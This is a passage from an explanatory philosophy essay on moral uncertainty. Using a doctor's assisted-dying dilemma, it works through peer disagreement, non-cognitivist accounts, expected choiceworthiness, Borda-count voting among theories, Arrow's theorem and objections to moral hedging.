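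This may not protect Ruth's ranking. Cosker-Rowland notes that two people can agree about almost everything else but disagree about a fundamental value, as friends often do about the moral status of animals. Ruth and Daniel seem to be like this, since they share three values and many verdicts. Daniel therefore resembles Ann much more than Clarisse, and his disagreement should carry weight.

On a steadfast view, Ruth may often keep her confidence even when a peer disagrees. Kieran Setiya supports this with the example of a community whose members share all our non-moral beliefs but think it right to kill innocent people brutally for the pleasure of the many. He says we should condemn them rather than defer to them, however many there are. Cosker-Rowland answers that being right about non-moral matters is no evidence of being right about morality, so we have no reason to consider these people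 our peers. If so, the example doesn't show that Ruth may ignore Daniel.

The steadfast view has a better argument. If Ruth's reasons support putting autonomy first, they still do after Daniel rejects them. Vavova compares Ruth's situation to seeing a wall that looks red and then hearing that the room has tricky lighting. Even if the wall is red and the report is false, you should be less sure of its colour. *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* tries to make the steadfast view less dogmatic through level-splitting, where Ruth could go on believing that autonomy comes first while doubting that her belief is justified. That is humbler than ignoring Daniel, but it is odd to say, "Autonomy comes first, though I may have no good reason to think so."

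Even if the steadfast view is correct, Ruth is still uncertain, because her credence stays at 0.7. Disagreement can only change how uncertain she is.

### What there is to be uncertain about

So far, Ruth's ranking has been a belief that could be mistaken. If non-cognitivism is true, it is an attitude, and it is less clear what her 0.7 measures. Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, a paper first published in 2002, turned this into an objection to non-cognitivism. As Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, summarises it, moral judgments vary in three ways:

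- Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment.
- Importance is how good or bad she thinks the thing is.
- Robustness is how stable her confidence is as she learns more.

Ruth may be equally sure that lying is wrong and that torture is wrong, but think torture is much worse. If moral judgments are beliefs, this is easy to explain, because her confidence that an act is wrong can vary separately from how bad she believes it is. If they are desires, it is harder to explain, because a desire seems to vary only in its strength and in how long it lasts. If its strength represents how bad she thinks the act is, nothing is left to represent how sure she is.

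Lenman and Michael Ridge respond by adding a belief about what an idealised version of oneself, or some other ideal adviser, would want. On their view, Ruth's doubt is about what that adviser would want. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) thinks that desires alone are enough, because people can want and not want the same thing. He draws on the psychologist K. J. Kaplan, who proposed in 1972 that the positive and negative sides of an attitude be measured separately. Suppose Ruth scores 8 out of 10 for wanting the doctor to help and 6 for wanting her not to, while a stranger who barely cares scores 2 and 0. Both differences are 2, but only Ruth is torn. On Makins's account, this kind of conflict plays the role of moral doubt.

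Ambivalence, like doubt, varies in degree and can make people hesitate. But someone may feel strongly pulled both ways and have no doubt about what is right. Makins also says that ambivalence calls for a different response from uncertain belief. Non-cognitivists therefore can't simply adopt decision rules designed for credences.

Lukas Gloor, who rejects moral realism, proposes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* replacing the phrase "moral uncertainty" with three more precise ideas. One is uncertainty about your idealized values, the values you would hold if you were perfectly wise and informed. Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser, where you can question historical figures or find out what you would believe if you had read Parfit and Singer at a different point in your life. Ruth's 0.7 could be her estimate of the chance that she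 would leave the retreat still putting autonomy first.

Gloor's second idea is that a person's values may be under-defined. Ruth might leave the retreat undecided, or come out with different rankings depending on whom she talked to first. In that case there is no hidden answer for her to find, and at some point she has to decide what to stand for. Further reflection may never settle the matter, so waiting until she is sure could be a mistake. Gloor thinks people often underestimate how under-defined their values are.

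The third idea is uncertainty about metaethics. Someone who doubts moral realism may still act as if it were true, because she thinks her actions matter less if it is false. Gloor also argues that moral uncertainty is hard to reconcile with confidence in realism, since a person who can't tell what the moral truth is has little basis for being sure that there is one. A realist could answer that people are often confident that a mathematical question has an answer before anyone finds it. Gloor replies that mathematicians agree on methods for finding answers and moral philosophers do not. This is close to the claim that debate cannot settle which ranking of values is right.

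### Choosing by credence and stakes

People can't work out what to do from moral uncertainty alone. Cosker-Rowland discusses the principle that an act is impermissible if you aren't justified in believing that it is permissible. This correctly implies that a police officer at a shooting range shouldn't shoot if she can't rule out that a cleaner is moving behind the targets. But the dying woman's doctor may not be justified in believing either that helping is permissible or that refusing is, and the principle would then forbid both.

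MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask which option a rational and morally conscientious person would choose, given her credences. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option according to a theory. A theory can be anything from a complete form of utilitarianism to a single disputed consideration, so Ruth's ranking would count once she had added measures and a rule for conflicts. Where the theories supply enough information, their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

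EC(A) = Σ Cᵢ(A) × P(Tᵢ)

Here Cᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to theory Tᵢ, and P(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in that theory. The formula has the same form as expected utility, with moral theories in place of outcomes.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) uses the example of a lottery winner who might give the money to a malaria charity or to close relatives.

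| | Charity | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial theory (credence 0.4) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Family theory (credence 0.6) | 40 | 60 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 424 | 40 |

The charity is the better choice even though the winner thinks the family theory is more likely to be true, because far more is at stake under the impartial theory. People treat ordinary risks the same way when they wear a seatbelt on a journey that will probably be safe.

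The main alternative is to follow the theory you think most likely, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, the lottery winner would give the money to family. Many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians seem to do something like this. The obvious drawback, which Hedden describes in *Does MITE Make Right?*, is that someone who is 51% confident that an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous, would have to ignore the second possibility.

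But this objection assumes that we can compare what is at stake on different theories. A theory that specifies how large the gaps between options are doesn't specify a unit for measuring them. We could multiply all the family theory's numbers by 50 without changing the theory, giving 2,000 for the charity and 3,000 for the family. Expected choiceworthiness would then be 1,600 for the charity and 1,804 for the family, so the formula would favor the family instead. To use the formula, the winner needs an exchange rate between the theories, which neither theory provides.

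Natural exchange rates between moral theories can have absurd results. In Hedden's example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion x to 12 billion x. If we compare the changes in total and average happiness one for one, someone who is unsure which of them matters should support the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure that it is the average. Multiplying the average view's numbers by a large constant could avoid this, but any particular constant seems arbitrary.

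The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a uniform exchange rate, which sets the same top score for every theory's best available option and the same bottom score for its worst. If those scores are 1 and 0, the lottery winner's family option gets 0.6 and the charity 0.4. With only two options, this method always gives the same answer as following the likelier theory, so it loses the sensitivity to stakes that made the formula attractive.

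A common scale may be easier to find when a person is uncertain because their own intuitions conflict. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, describes a woman who wonders whether she may eat a fish. If animal suffering is negligible, she scores eating it at 1 and going without at −1. She then uses the same unit to score the options as if animal suffering mattered as much as human suffering. Missing the meal would be just as disappointing, so it stays at −1, but eating the fish now scores −6. With a credence of 0.5 in each view, eating the fish has an expected score of −2.5, compared with −1 for going without, so she should not eat it.

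She can compare the two views because she built both in the same unit. Someone torn between Ross's theory and Singer's can't compare them as easily, and Aboodi thinks this difficulty is typical of uncertainty that comes from disagreement with peers. So Ruth may be able to put both rankings on one scale if she is unsure because she is drawn to both, but she may not be able to if she is unsure only because Daniel disagrees.

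Makins suggests that Ruth could ask how much she would want each option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Her answers would share a scale because they would all be her own desires. This also works for views that assign no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments. But two people with the same credences could then rationally make different choices because one of them cares less about doing what morality requires. Makins accepts that people balance moral commitments against other concerns. His theory is about rational choice, so it may not help someone who wants to know what she morally ought to do.

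### When theories give only an order

Some moral theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, so we can't multiply those differences by our credence in each theory. MacAskill treated such cases as a vote in which each theory is weighted by our credence in it, and he used the Borda count to score the options. With three options, a theory's best option gets 2 points, its middle option 1 and its worst 0. We multiply each theory's points by our credence in it, then add up the results for each option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, scores an option under each theory by how many others it beats minus how many beat it, which produces the same order.

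Suppose Ruth has to vote on a broad law on assisted dying, a narrow law and a ban, and divides her credence among three moral theories.

| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | a | b | c |
| 0.35 | c | b | a |
| 0.25 | b | c | a |

The scores are:

- a: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.80
- b: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25
- c: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95

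The Borda count recommends the narrow law, while My Favourite Theory recommends the broad one. Ruth would also choose the broad law if she picked the option most likely to be best. Yet she has a credence of 0.60 that the broad law is the worst of the three. She is certain that the narrow law is not the worst, though it is probably not the best.

The Borda count has a serious flaw, however, because adding an option can reverse how it ranks two others. Suppose the dying woman's doctor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that ranks helping her (a) above refusing (b), and 0.4 in one that ranks refusing above helping. With two options, the better one gets 1 point and the other 0, so helping wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a third option (c), in which the doctor refuses and falsely tells the woman that no other doctor would help. The first theory ranks the options a, b, c. The second ranks them b, c,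 a, because on that theory even the lie is better than ending a life. With three options, the best gets 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0. Helping now scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and refusing scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so under the Borda count the doctor should refuse.

Each theory still ranks helping and refusing as it did before, and both rank lying below an honest refusal. It is hard to believe that the doctor should refuse just because she could also have lied. Scoring each option against all possible options, available or not, would avoid this problem. But Gustafsson objects that there seem to be infinitely many possible options, so the scores would usually be undefined.

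The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining orders avoids every problem of this sort. Applied to a finite number of theories with fixed credences and three or more options, his theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive order, whatever complete orders the theories supply.
- If every theory ranks one option above another, the rule does too.
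- The way the rule orders two options depends only on how the theories order those two.
- No single theory determines the whole order regardless of what the others say.

The Borda count violates the third condition, as the doctor's case shows, and My Favourite Theory violates the fourth. Another rule is to compare options two at a time and prefer the one with more credence behind it. This can violate the first condition by producing a cycle like the one Ines, Jack and Kofi ran into.

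Arrow's theorem is less damaging for moral uncertainty than for democracy. Letting one voter decide everything is unfair to the other voters, but theories are not owed fairness. Perhaps a theory with a credence of 0.99 should determine almost every decision, though this is much harder to defend for a theory with a credence of 0.40. In many cases, the problem also doesn't arise. In Ruth's vote on the three laws, no theory ranks the narrow law last, so there is no cycle, and the narrow law beats both alternatives in pairwise comparisons. Finally, the theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the theories' rankings. It doesn't apply to expected choiceworthiness, which uses the size of the gaps between options, provided those gaps can be measured on a common scale.

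Gustafsson has another objection to rules that don't use a common scale. He defended My Favourite Theory with Olle Torpman in 2014, but now thinks it can lead people to follow plans that are worse according to every theory they take seriously. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, S and T. A new argument will soon raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, and the choice you face afterwards depends on which one it is.

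| | Value of going up | Value of going down |
|---|---|---|
| If the argument favours S | 5 on S, 1 on T | 4 on both |
| If the argument favours T | 1 on S, 5 on T | 4 on both |

Under My Favourite Theory, you go up in either case. But if S is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always going down would give 4. The figures are the same if T is true. So you know in advance that your plan has a lower expected value than always going down, whichever theory is true, and you can work this out without comparing the two theories' units.

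You would also go up both times if you followed the Borda count or Lockhart's proposal. You could avoid the bad plan by deciding now to go down and sticking to it, but Gustafsson thinks a conscientious person would not ignore the new argument when it came up. The case therefore counts against trying to do without a common scale, though it doesn't show where such a scale would come from.

### Theories that take over

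Sensitivity to stakes has its own drawback. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.999 in a theory on which helping the woman is 10 points better than refusing, and 0.001 in one on which helping is much worse. The likelier theory contributes 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 points in favour of helping. If helping is more than 9,990 points worse on the other theory, refusing has the higher expected choiceworthiness. By that standard Ruth should refuse, although she is almost certain that the theory opposed to helping is false.

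The problem becomes extreme if Daniel's ranking gives lexical priority to protecting life. Numbers can then represent every possible trade-off only if the smallest loss of life counts as infinitely bad. Multiplying an infinite loss by 0.001, or by any credence above zero, still gives an infinite loss. So unless Ruth is completely certain that Daniel is wrong, his ranking determines what she should do.

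If Ruth also has a tiny credence in a second lexical theory, on which respecting the woman's choice is infinitely good, the two theories don't cancel out. She has to add plus infinity to minus infinity, and the result is undefined, so the other theories, including the one she believes, make no difference.

One response is to deny that such theories belong in the formula. Hedden discusses an absolutist who thinks murder is worse than doing nothing and saving someone is better, but that no chance of saving someone justifies any risk of murder. Standard decision theory assumes that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is acceptable for a large enough chance of the best one. The absolutist rejects this, so ordinary numbers can't represent her view. Hedden takes this as evidence that we can't weigh all serious moral theories in a single framework.

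Another response is to limit how much influence a theory can have. Under the Borda count with three options, a theory with a credence of 0.001 can contribute at most 0.002 points to any option. But a view that really does have more at stake then no longer counts for more. Makins notes that domination by unlikely theories and sensitivity to stakes are "two sides of the same coin", so anyone who wants some sensitivity has to decide how much is too much. On his proposal, a person who would not want anything infinitely, even if a lexical theory were true, can avoid letting that theory determine their choices.

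### Uncertainty about the rule

Each of these rules has drawbacks, so Ruth could reasonably be unsure which to follow. She would then need a rule for choosing between rules, and may be unsure about that too. This resembles Hare's regress of principles. MacAskill and colleagues set aside uncertainty about which theory of rational choice is correct, because a full treatment would need its own book.

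The regress sometimes ends. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 in My Favourite Theory and 0.4 in the Borda count when she votes on the three laws. My Favourite Theory ranks them a (broad), b (narrow), c (ban), and the Borda count ranks them b, c, a.

1. She applies both rules to her uncertainty about the rules. My Favourite Theory follows the likelier rule, so its order is still a, b, c. The Borda count gives b 1.4 points, a 1.2 and c 0.4, so its order is now b, a, c. The rules still recommend different laws.
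2. She applies both rules again, to these two new orders. My Favourite Theory still recommends a. The Borda count now gives a 1.6 points and b 1.4, so it recommends a as well.

From here on, both rules recommend the broad law, so Ruth no longer needs to know which rule is correct. But the result is not very reassuring, because she thinks this law has a 60% chance of being the worst. With other rules or other credences, the recommendations might still disagree. At some point she may have to follow a rule without knowing whether it is the right one, as people do whenever they reason about anything.

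### Whether moral uncertainty is relevant at all

Some philosophers think this search for a rule is a mistake. According to Elizabeth Harman, what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true and on what they believe about the ordinary facts, but not on their moral doubts. One of her examples is a father who comes to suspect that driving is incompatible with women's proper role and refuses to teach his teenage daughter to drive. If moral doubts affected what people ought to do, he might in some sense be acting rightly, but Harman thinks he is not doing so in any interesting sense.

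Hedden defends a similar view by comparing moral ignorance with ignorance of facts. If you give a friend pills that you justifiably believe are painkillers, but they are rat poison, we need a sense of "ought" in which you did what you ought to have done. This is because you couldn't have known about the poison, you needed guidance you could use, and you are not to blame. Hedden doubts that these reasons carry over to moral ignorance. If basic moral truths can be known by reflection alone, they are in principle available to everyone, however hard they are to find. He also thinks that moral hedging, or choosing so as to minimise expected wrongness, arguably shows a kind of fetishism, because a good doctor cares about her patient's pain and wishes, not about keeping her own expected wrongdoing low.

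The charge of fetishism is weaker when people are uncertain about what to care about. A doctor who can't decide how much her patient's wishes should count against the loss of the patient's life may be thinking only about her patient. Hedden warns against overstating the objection and accepts that uncertain people often have ordinary moral reasons to keep thinking.

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, argues that people need guidance about morality for much the same reason they need it about facts. Someone who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only make her best try, and "Do whatever is actually right" doesn't tell her what that would be. In the father's case, Sepielli says the relevant probability is how likely his view about women is to be true, not how likely he thinks it is. Sepielli puts that probability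 at about zero, so the father's belief in the view doesn't make his refusal right.

This deals with the father, but only for people who already agree that his view is absurd. Ruth and Daniel would each use their own moral judgment to estimate how likely it is that life comes first, so they might also disagree about the doctor's best try. Sepielli adds that an act can't be someone's best try unless she is sure that it is. A doctor who doubts the decision rules as well as the rankings would find that standard hard to meet.

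The doctor can still do some things without choosing a rule. Hedden accepts that something has gone wrong with a person who takes an option she is certain is worse than another. Suppose a psychiatrist could assess the woman that afternoon, and the wait would cause her almost no extra pain. Ruth has reason to want the assessment because it would help show whether the request is settled, and Daniel has reason to want it because it might prevent a death. If the doctor is sure that getting the assessment is better on both rankings than deciding at once, she should call the psychiatrist.
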